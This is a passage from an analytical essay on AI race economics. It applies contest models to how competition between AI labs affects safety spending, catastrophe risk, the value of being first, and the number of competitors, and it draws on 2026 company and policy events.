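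Anthropic's commercial success fits this account. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is critical of Amodei, observes that his company is currently winning the AI race. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading 11 days before it announced the delay. But the success may come from better models rather than from care. Success may even be what makes the company careful, since a company that is ahead risks less by being careful, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when each team knows its own capability.

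Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts part of the recruiting story because candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

Amodei acknowledges that care does not always help a company commercially, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for slower development, he wrote that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. A slowdown would be unnecessary if competition for customers and staff produced enough care. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain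 confidence in American developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Care inside the laboratories is a harder test, because customers do not see it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that developers have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. This is consistent with developers taking more care when customers are watching, but it could also mean that they consider internal use less dangerous.

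Safety training may also make the product less capable, an effect researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as how far a model's score on general tests drops after safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the tax as still significant, but proposes a training method that largely avoids it.

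Part of the safety tax seems to come from clumsy training methods rather than from safety itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces some of it to training a model to imitate whole answers that it did not write, which disturbs its general reasoning. Training does less damage when it concentrates on the parts of the model's own answers that matter for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds specially written material to the text a model first learns from, and finds only a marginal effect on general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one reduces the other.

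So a safe model need not be much less capable than an unsafe one. But these scores don't measure the staff, computing power and weeks of testing needed to make the model safe, which matter most in a close race. On present evidence, some care helps developers attract customers and staff, but the most demanding precautions slow them down.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would be how a developer's precautions change when a rival catches up. If precautions take time, the developer should test each new model for fewer days as its lead shrinks. If they cost only money, and the developer can pay once it knows it is ahead, testing should stay the same. If they attract customers, a closer rival should make the developer test more. Developers' published safety policies don't provide this evidence, because they list precautions without the time or money spent on each. Outside evaluators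 working inside the companies, whom Amodei wants the law to require, could record the days, staff and computing power used to test each model.

A rule that applied to every developer would provide another test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that no company may use a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Waiting would not put any covered company behind another. If companies that refuse to wait on their own accepted such a rule, they probably refused earlier because they feared falling behind. If they still objected, they might dislike the delay itself, or fear a rival in a country where the rule did not apply.

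## Who is harmed when the winner is dangerous

A rival that cuts corners to win may hurt the losers, every competitor including itself, or people who were never in the race. A country that gets a new weapon first threatens the country that comes second. An AI system that escapes control could ruin every laboratory, and an untested drug could injure patients. Rivals spend more when losing would hurt them, but harm to outsiders doesn't affect their spending. A race with little spending can therefore still be very dangerous.

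### When losing does harm

In most of the contests so far, losers went without the prize but suffered nothing more, so V was both the winner's own gain and the gap between winning and losing. Suppose instead that the loser suffers a harm, H, because its rival won, and let V stand only for the winner's own gain. A rival that wins with probability p and spends x then expects

pV − (1 − p)H − x

which is the same as

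p(V + H) − H − x

The standalone H term is the same whatever the rival spends, so it does not affect that decision. The rival therefore spends as if the prize were V + H. Enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also widens the gap between winning and losing.

In a raffle between two rivals, each spends a quarter of the effective prize, V + H. If V is 100 and H is 60, each spends 40, compared with 25 if H were zero. Each then expects half of 100, minus half of 60, minus 40, which is a loss of 20. But a rival that dropped out would lose 60, because the other would be certain to win, so both stay in.

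The table compares this with other kinds of harm when V is 100.

| Who loses 60 | Each rival spends | Each rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 |
| The loser | 40 | −20 |
| Both rivals, whoever wins | 25 | −35 |
| Bystanders | 25 | 25 |

As in Tan's model, a harm that both rivals suffer whoever wins does not change how much they spend, unless their own conduct affects how likely or large the harm is.

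Harm to losers also raises the limit on two rivals' average total spending from V to V + H. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries's proof of the lower limit relies on each rival being able to get zero by spending nothing, but here a rival that spends nothing may lose H. In the two-rival raffle, total spending is (V + H)/2, which exceeds the prize when H is greater than V. With five rivals in the raffle, each of whom loses H if any other wins, total spending exceeds a prize of 100 when H is above 25. In an all-pay auction between two rivals, average total spending exceeds the prize whenever H is above zero. If V is 100 and H is 60, they spend 160 between them on average, and each expects to lose 60, the same as if it had conceded.

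Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, analysed a raffle between two rivals. Each gets W for winning and L for losing, and either payoff can also depend on what both rivals spend. When the payoffs don't depend on spending, each rival spends (W − L)/4. Spending then depends only on the difference between W and L, so rivals who get 100 for winning and −60 for losing spend the same as rivals who get 160 for winning and nothing for losing.

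Their formula also covers harm that grows with a rival's effort. Suppose W is 100, L is zero, and every dollar the winner spends costs the loser 50 cents. Each rival then spends about 29 instead of 25, because losing is worse. If instead each dollar a rival spends costs the other 50 cents no matter who wins, each still spends 25 but ends up 12.50 worse off.

### Caring which rival wins

With three or more rivals, a loser may mind one winner much more than another. Linster's *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (1993) lets each player value each possible winner differently. Tullock's contest is the special case in which losers don't care who beats them.

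*Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) compares two of Linster's raffles with all-pay auctions. In one of these raffles, three players have positions on a line. For example, winning might be worth 100 to each player, a neighbour's victory 50, and a victory by the player at the far end 25. The middle player then spends 8 and the outer two spend 16 each, so the middle player wins only 20 per cent of the time, although its victory would be the best outcome for the three together.

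In the all-pay auction, the middle player spends nothing and never wins, while the outer two spend 75 between them on average. Klose and Kovenock explain this with reach, the most that a player would spend to win rather than see a particular rival win. The outer players have a reach of 75 against each other, but the middle player's reach is only 50 against either. If more players with moderate positions are added, there is still an equilibrium in which all the moderates stay out. In a very decisive contest, the players who most fear each other may therefore do all the spending.

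Linster's other example has two players with shared interests and a third opposed to both. If the partners do not care about each other's success, each of the three wins a third of the time, but if a partner's victory is worth 80 per cent as much as one's own, the opponent wins 47 per cent of the time. Each partner spends less because it hopes the other will spend instead. Two friendly laboratories that both fear a third might therefore do less to stop it than their fear would suggest.

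Linster, Slate and Waller report a test of this prediction in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, with two sessions of 18 students playing in groups of three. The partners' joint spending fell from 41 tokens to 27 when their interests were more closely aligned, close to the predicted fall from 43 to 27.

These effects arise only when losers care a good deal about who wins. Klose and Kovenock's *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities* shows that the usual equilibrium of an all-pay auction generally still holds when a loser's payoff depends only slightly on who wins. When it depends more strongly, even identical players may get different payoffs.

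A winner may also harm only some of the losers. Boosey and Brown (2022), in *Network Contest Games*, model a raffle whose winner affects only the players linked to it in a network. If the effect is harmful, players spend more, and those with the most links raise their spending the most because they are the most exposed.

### Paying for nobody to win

If losing is bad enough, rivals may prefer that nobody gets the prize. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller with one item and several possible buyers. Each buyer places its own value on the item and is harmed if another buyer gets it, by an amount that depends on which buyer that is. A buyer can refuse to take part, but that does not protect it from this harm.

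The seller can use this fear to charge even the buyers who get nothing. Suppose each of two countries values a weapon at 100 and would lose 150 if the other got it. The seller announces that if one country refuses to take part, the other will get the weapon. Each country will then pay up to 150 to prevent that, so the seller can collect 300 and keep the weapon. Selling it would bring in only 250, the buyer's value plus the harm it avoids. If the harm were 60, selling the weapon would bring in 160 and keeping it only 120. Jehiel and colleagues proved that a seller who knows the buyers' values and harms earns the most by selling to nobody if every possible buyer would do more harm to the others than the item is worth to that buyer.

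The motivating example was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia did not need the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine an estimated $5 billion a year, which was itself a good reason to give the weapons up.

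A boycott would not solve the buyers' problem. If they all refused to take part, none would pay anything, but any one of them could then go back and buy the weapon for slightly less than it would be willing to pay. The seller also judges less well when only the buyers know how much harm they would do. A buyer's offer shows how much it wants the weapon but not how much it would hurt others, so the seller has to rely on average harm. In one of the paper's examples, buyers' values and the harm they would do each range from 0 to 1. If the highest-value buyer valued the weapon at 0.8, the seller would sell to it even if it would do harm of 0.9.

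Nobody owns the prize in an AI race, so rivals who want nobody to win cannot pay an owner to withhold it. They would have to reach an agreement with each other. In the raffle with V at 100 and H at 60, each would pay up to 20 to have the contest cancelled.

### Harm to bystanders

Neither rival's expected profit includes harm to people outside the contest. If the winner's product does B of harm to bystanders, the two rivals in the raffle for 100 still spend 25 each, whether B is 1 or 1 billion. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) makes the same point about scientists competing for research funding. It allows the effort they put into applications to benefit or harm society, which changes the competition's value to society but not how hard the scientists work.

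Real people may not be so indifferent. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown had groups of six people play the network contest in a laboratory. In some networks, a victory by a well-connected player would harm many others. The less connected players in these networks spent well above the predicted amount, and Boosey and Brown suggest that some may have wanted to spare the rest of the group from that harm. But spending more also improved their own chances of winning, so this is only suggestive evidence of concern for others.

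If effort itself makes harm more likely, rivals still ignore the harm to bystanders, but anything that makes them compete harder now increases that harm. Suppose each dollar of effort adds a dollar to the expected harm to the public. The rivals in the ordinary raffle spend 50 in total and cause 50 in expected harm. If each would also lose 60 from the other's victory, they spend 80 and cause 80 in expected harm. A law that made each rival pay for the expected harm from its own effort would halve both spending and harm in either case.

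Rivals spend less when their spending endangers them. If each dollar either rival spends adds 25 cents to the expected loss of each, they each spend $20 instead of $25 in the ordinary raffle. This is still more than is best for the pair, because each rival ignores the 25 cents that its dollar adds to the other's expected loss.

Shifting costs onto outsiders has the opposite effect. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a contest, first studied by Skaperdas and Gan, in which entrepreneurs borrow the money they spend and the loser goes bankrupt. Each entrepreneur spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter, because the lender bears the loss if the entrepreneur loses. Legal liability for accidents has a similar weakness, because a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for has no financial reason to worry about the excess.

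### "A worse rival would win otherwise"

Competitors often defend racing by saying that a worse rival would win if they held back. Two hostile countries can both be right that the other's victory would hurt them. Each then adds that harm, H, to its prize and spends more, and their odds stay even. But if each races because it believes the other is more careless, at least one is racing because of a mistake.

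Two countries can also fear each other without either being aggressive. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly likes it best if neither does, but would arm if it expected the other to. Neither knows the other's preferences, and there is a small chance that the other would arm regardless. A peaceful country may therefore arm out of fear, which gives its equally peaceful rival a reason to do the same.

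Whether fear of a worse rival justifies racing depends on what the rival would do if one held back. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −60, and a disaster is worth −1,000 to both sides and leaves no winner. The risk of disaster is 2 per cent if both sides hold back and 22 per cent if both race, and in either case they are equally likely to win. If only one side races, the risk is 20 per cent, and the side that holds back has a 10 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster.

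If its rival is certain to race, a side expects to lose 204 by racing and 235 by holding back, so it should race. But if both hold back, each expects to lose less than 1. If the rival will either race regardless or copy what the side does, the side should race only if it is at least 87 per cent sure that the rival will race regardless. The table shows how this threshold changes with the losses from defeat and disaster.

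| | Defeat costs 60 | Defeat costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Disaster costs 1,000 | 87% | 62% |

The zero appears when defeat is three times as bad as disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning about this way of thinking by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They argue that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

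*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues against treating defeat and disaster as the same kind of loss. In its two-country model, the winner gains an advantage over the loser, but an uncontrolled superintelligence is a separate harm that falls on everyone and can exceed the value of a safe victory. A country that counts both outcomes as "losing" will underestimate the danger of winning with an unsafe system.

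A worse defeat can also be a reason not to race, if an agreement would prevent either side from winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this choice, assuming that states consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe. It concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting the assumption could make breaking the agreement more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low, because a state that raced and lost would suffer less. In the example where disaster is a loss of 100, suppose both sides get zero if both hold back. If defeat is a loss of 60, a side should race when it thinks its rival is at least 12 per cent likely to race. If defeat is a loss of 300, that threshold rises to 44 per cent.

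*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no opponent is certain to race, and that holding back makes the others much less likely to do so. A country that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may therefore cause one. The paper takes no position on whether to race against an opponent that would race no matter what. It also argued that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the movement of talent between leading laboratories and countries. That evidence is from 2025 and may no longer hold. Even after a race has begun, whether to slow down depends on whether the rival would slow down in response.

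The public should also judge the claim differently from the competitors, because a laboratory's loss to a rival hurts the public only if the rival's system would do the public more harm than the laboratory's own.

### What would settle it

The best evidence that a competitor fears a particular rival winning would be that it reacts more strongly to that rival's progress than to equal progress by a friendlier one. For example, an American laboratory might speed up more when a Chinese competitor catches up than when another American one does. The comparison would have to account for lost sales, because a friendly rival in the same market may take more customers than a hostile one abroad.

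If competitors fear a shared disaster, new evidence that their own systems are dangerous should slow them down, even if no rival or law has changed. They should also be willing to stop if every rival stopped, whereas a competitor that feared only defeat would carry on and win. If competitors ignore harm to bystanders, a law that made them pay for it should slow them down. A competitor that already fully accounted for that harm would have little reason to change.

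Models cannot replace this evidence. In Gan's scenario with three laboratories, coordination would lower the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone would lower it by 63. The other 6 points arise because each laboratory ignores the danger to the others. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce an assumed amount of racing, so the split illustrates how the model works rather than measuring real laboratories' motives.

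In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even at substantial risk to themselves, and their position in the race affected their choices. Researchers could separate the motives more cleanly by running the same game with the harm falling on the loser, on all the players or on a charity. If players behaved like the rivals in the raffle, only harm to the loser would make them race harder, and the amount taken from the charity would make no difference.

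## How much of the haste comes from the prize for being first

A firm in a race may hurry because a delayed gain is worth less, because the first to finish wins a prize, or because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others. Gan's model of AI laboratories, published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure how much each reason matters.

### The model

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, while another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose.

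In this model, using a capable AI and training a stronger one are both dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up every month and reduces the danger. A slower lab has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's numbers, delay lowers the risk because the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of them all. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins the prize, V. Lab i's chance of winning is

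e^(−κTᵢ)/(e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N))

Here N is the number of labs, T is the month in which a lab finishes, and κ measures how much finishing early helps. Economists call this a logit contest. It is Hirshleifer's gap rule with finishing dates in place of efforts, so if every lab finished a month sooner, each lab's chance of winning would stay the same. When κ is zero, each lab has a 1/N chance of winning regardless of when it finishes.

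### When a lab will slow down

Suppose that one more month of delay by all N labs would lower the total hazard of the takeoff period by m. If only one lab delays, it removes m/N, because each lab creates an equal share of the hazard. Removing 1 per cent of hazard raises a lab's expected value by about 1 per cent.

The delay costs that lab ρ, the monthly discount rate, and some of its chance of winning. If the labs are level, a month's delay lowers its chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by V and dividing by the lab's expected value, V/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where

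π = V/(V + NB)

is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab will slow down only if m/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by N gives the condition

m ≥ Nρ + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, nobody's chance of winning would change and the labs would count the whole hazard. They would accept the delay if

m ≥ ρ

Gan writes r for ρ.

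The main scenario has three labs, with ρ at 0.25 per cent a month, π at a half and κ at 0.075. The winner ends up worth four times as much as each loser. A one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent. A one-month lead raises it only to 35 per cent, but that still adds 2.5 per cent to the lab's expected value, ten times what it gains from having its money a month sooner. A racing lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove hazard of at least 8.25 per cent, whereas under a common rule the labs would accept the delay for 0.25 per cent.

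### Why the contest's share depends on the order of removal

The table shows what happens in Gan's scenario when we remove one or both causes of extra haste. Removing the contest makes the prize a lottery, and removing the hazard externality makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay (%) | Computing power spent on capability (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
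|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest removed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Hazard externality removed | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 per cent, which is only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

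The contest's share of the risk depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize. Removing either cause alone therefore eliminates most of the risk.

### How much the scenario assumes

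Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. He fitted κ to that pace, so the calculation attributes to the contest any haste that the other causes don't explain. It therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast while knowing that the danger is this great, but it cannot show that real labs hurry because of the prize.

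Labs may simply think the danger is smaller. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 per cent, the contest's share of the reduction is 69 per cent if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second, an average of 44 per cent. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, three labs would put more than half their computing power into capability even without a contest, because a month's delay would remove so little hazard. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed, so the comparison is loose. But a lab that put its own risk in that range would hurry even without a prize for being first.

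The results are also sensitive to the strength of the contest. Halving either κ or π lowers the racing risk from 75 to 49 per cent. Doubling κ raises it to 81 per cent, and labs then spend nothing on customers. Only the product of κ and π affects how fast labs race when they are level, so an observer could not tell from their speed alone whether the prize is large or a short lead is valuable.

Under the common rule in the table, labs would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months at the best common pace and carry a 47 per cent risk. That is still much lower than 75 per cent, but most of the reduction in the main result comes from a much longer delay, which would be far harder to enforce.

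### Publication, safety research and the White House accord

Gan finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would end. The hazard externality would also disappear, because any lab's research would bring forward every lab's finishing date and add to a danger they all share. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against time saved the way the group would. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a lab that published late or kept some research private would still have a head start. Publication would also let rivals abroad use the findings.

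Requiring more safety research helps less. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, it would raise the share it uses for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent. The labs in this example stop serving customers, which real companies could not afford to do. Gan leaves revenue during the takeoff out of the labs' calculations, so he probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

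Better safety techniques also make the labs speed up. The extra speed cancels only 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit in most of Gan's examples, but all of it in the raffle between speed and care described earlier.

On 29 September 2026, the American president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work.

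A voluntary promise to slow down would not last in the model either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab kept to the common rule's pace anyway, the other two would cut their capability spending from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three.

These conclusions depend on each lab choosing its pace only once. If labs can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the accord's auditors might help by revealing when a lab speeds up. However, the accord does not require the auditors' findings to be public.

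### How long a lead lasts

The value of being first depends partly on how soon others catch up. One measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

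Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

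A lag of three to ten months limits what a leader can charge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader and scored only three points lower on a general index. But it also observed that the gap resets with every round of releases. A company that stays a few months ahead can keep earning more than its followers, but it has to keep racing to do so.

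### Whether the leader keeps the market

Revenue measures the prize more directly, and so far the early leader, OpenAI, has not kept its lead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which had been much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Anthropic took 63 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue, but OpenAI was still growing by nearly 50 per cent a quarter.

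OpenAI's growth then stopped, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company ended November with sales at an annual rate of $50 billion, the same as two months before and 20 per cent below its target. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If the model caused the whole shortfall, one weak release cost OpenAI about $12 billion a year in sales.

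This may be weaker evidence of a steep prize than it seems, because GPT-6.2 was not clearly behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the two companies' best public models were tied on Epoch AI's capability index in late November. Customers were apparently responding to something other than a lead in capability. Price may be part of it, since Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter.

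By Parekh's figures, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion. They may have expected the two companies to share the market, but they would also have valued them about equally if they were sure that one would take everything and had no idea which.

On this evidence, AI companies compete for a series of large but temporary prizes, rather than the single final prize in Gan's model. A company with a disappointing AI model can recover with the next one, which makes any one defeat less damaging, but the winner can never relax.

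### The case for a decisive lead

Today's market may be a poor guide to a race in which AI does most of the research. In Gan's model, research with the same computing power is ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second. A lab three months behind, which is about the lag of the best open-weight model today, would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished.

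Money could widen the gap further. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. The leaders' advantage may also be larger than it looks from public models. According to Parekh, OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than any it has released.

But the follower in this example also speeds up, and finishes three months after the leader. A short lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, such as by locking in customers, blocking its rivals' research or gaining the military power that Katzke and Futerman discuss. The revenue loop did not stop Anthropic from overtaking a larger rival. By Parekh's count, Anthropic has committed to buy about $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion, so neither can easily outspend the other.

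The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on what happens in the months between the first lab's success and the second's. Gan represents this with the parameters κ and π, which he did not estimate from market data. If a three-month lead settled the contest, κ would be far higher than 0.075. At 0.075, a three-month lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to only 39 per cent.

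### What scientists lose by coming second

Scientists also race to be first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much structural biologists lose when another team beats them to a discovery. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whose records let Hill and Stein identify teams racing to make the same discovery and see which came first. The losers' papers were less likely to appear in top journals and received 21 per cent fewer citations. In Hill and Stein's 2023 draft, the losers were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, and they concluded that these contests are not winner-take-all.

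Scientists think the penalty is much larger. They estimated that a team beaten to a discovery would get 59 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine. If citations were the whole reward and two teams were racing, Gan's π would be 12 per cent with the actual penalty and 42 per cent with the scientists' estimate.

That fear seems to affect their work. Kellogg Insight reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on less important proteins, and that their results were of significantly lower quality. Important proteins may also attract larger teams, which could explain some of the speed, but larger teams would not normally do worse work.

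AI companies may overestimate how much they would lose by coming second in the same way. Their haste depends on the prize they expect, even if the real one is smaller. In Gan's scenario, labs that came to believe π was 25 per cent instead of 50 would slow down enough to lower the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. The comparison with science is limited, though, because a biologist who is beaten to a result can still publish and has usually learned something useful, while an AI company that falls behind may be unable to pay for its next model.

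### What would settle it

The most useful figure we lack is the labs' own confidential estimate of the risk at full speed. If their estimates are below about 12 per cent, Gan's model can explain their haste without a contest, and better evidence of danger might slow them more than a smaller prize would. If the estimates are much higher, the labs must either expect a large reward for being early or be ignoring even more of the danger than Gan assumes.

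Anthropic's share price could help measure that reward. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that fell six weeks behind two equally advanced rivals would lose about 4 per cent of its expected value, before counting any reduction in danger. Researchers could compare this with how much the shares move when Anthropic announces an unexpected delay or a rival releases an unexpectedly good model. They would need several such events, since a rival's success may also convince investors that the whole market is larger than they thought.

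Evaluators with access to the leading labs' unreleased models could test whether a lead can become decisive by comparing those models every few months. If automated research makes leads compound, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's earlier level should grow as AI takes over more of the work. If the lag stays at a few months, the evaluators should check whether customers and researchers still move to the follower once it catches up, because a leader that kept them anyway would have won a lasting prize from a short lead.

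## Whether more rivals mean more risk

Antitrust authorities usually want more competitors, because customers who can go elsewhere tend to get lower prices and better products. In a race for a dangerous technology, however, competition might lead firms to neglect precaution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the industry among more firms makes the race to AGI more dangerous. But a year earlier Polborn, one of those colleagues, had found in his own model that two rivals are worse than three or more.

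### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that its AGI causes a disaster but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

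Adding a wait to the earlier raffle between speed and care shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm with resources R puts a share s into speed and so reaches AGI at a hazard rate of Rs a year. As before, s is also the chance of disaster if that firm wins, V is the winner's gain and L is every firm's loss in a disaster. When n identical firms all choose the same s, their combined hazard rate is H = nRs, and each firm expects

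[(1 − s)V/n − sL] × H/(ρ + H)

The term in brackets is the average value of AGI's arrival to a firm, before anyone knows who will win. The other factor discounts that value for the time until AGI arrives, as in Loury's model.

The table shows the equilibrium chance of disaster, in per cent, when V and L are both 1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. Resources of 1, if spent entirely on speed, would produce AGI in a year on average.

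| Number of firms | Firms share resources of 1 | Each firm has 0.1 | Each firm has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| 10 | 29 | 29 | 31 |

If ten firms share the same pool of resources instead of one firm owning it all, the risk rises from 14 to 29 per cent and the average wait falls from about seven years to three and a half. A lone firm hurries only because it is impatient, whereas a firm with rivals also hurries because it can gain at their expense.

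### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from AGI but race anyway. In the example, the critical size is 2 + V/L, which is three firms when V and L are equal. With five firms that each have resources of 1, AGI's arrival is worth −0.14 to each firm. They keep racing because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer if a rival caused a disaster. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, gives the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

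Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster only below the critical size. Above that size, it raises the risk. In the example, two firms with resources of 0.1 each would wait 21 years on average for AGI, which they expect to benefit from, so they hurry. With ten times the resources, they would wait only about two years. Going faster would then save them less time, so they take more care, and the risk falls from 24 to 21 per cent.

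Five firms expect to lose from AGI, so each has a reason to go slowly and delay it. But if all five have ten times the resources, AGI will come within about nine months on average, and one firm's restraint hardly delays it. Each firm therefore puts slightly more into speed, and the risk rises from 27 to 28 per cent.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pay for both safety and new capabilities. But nobody knows the critical size. In the example, it is 12 firms if the gain from winning is ten times a firm's loss from a disaster, but barely more than two if the loss is ten times the gain. Extra resources for three developers would make the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

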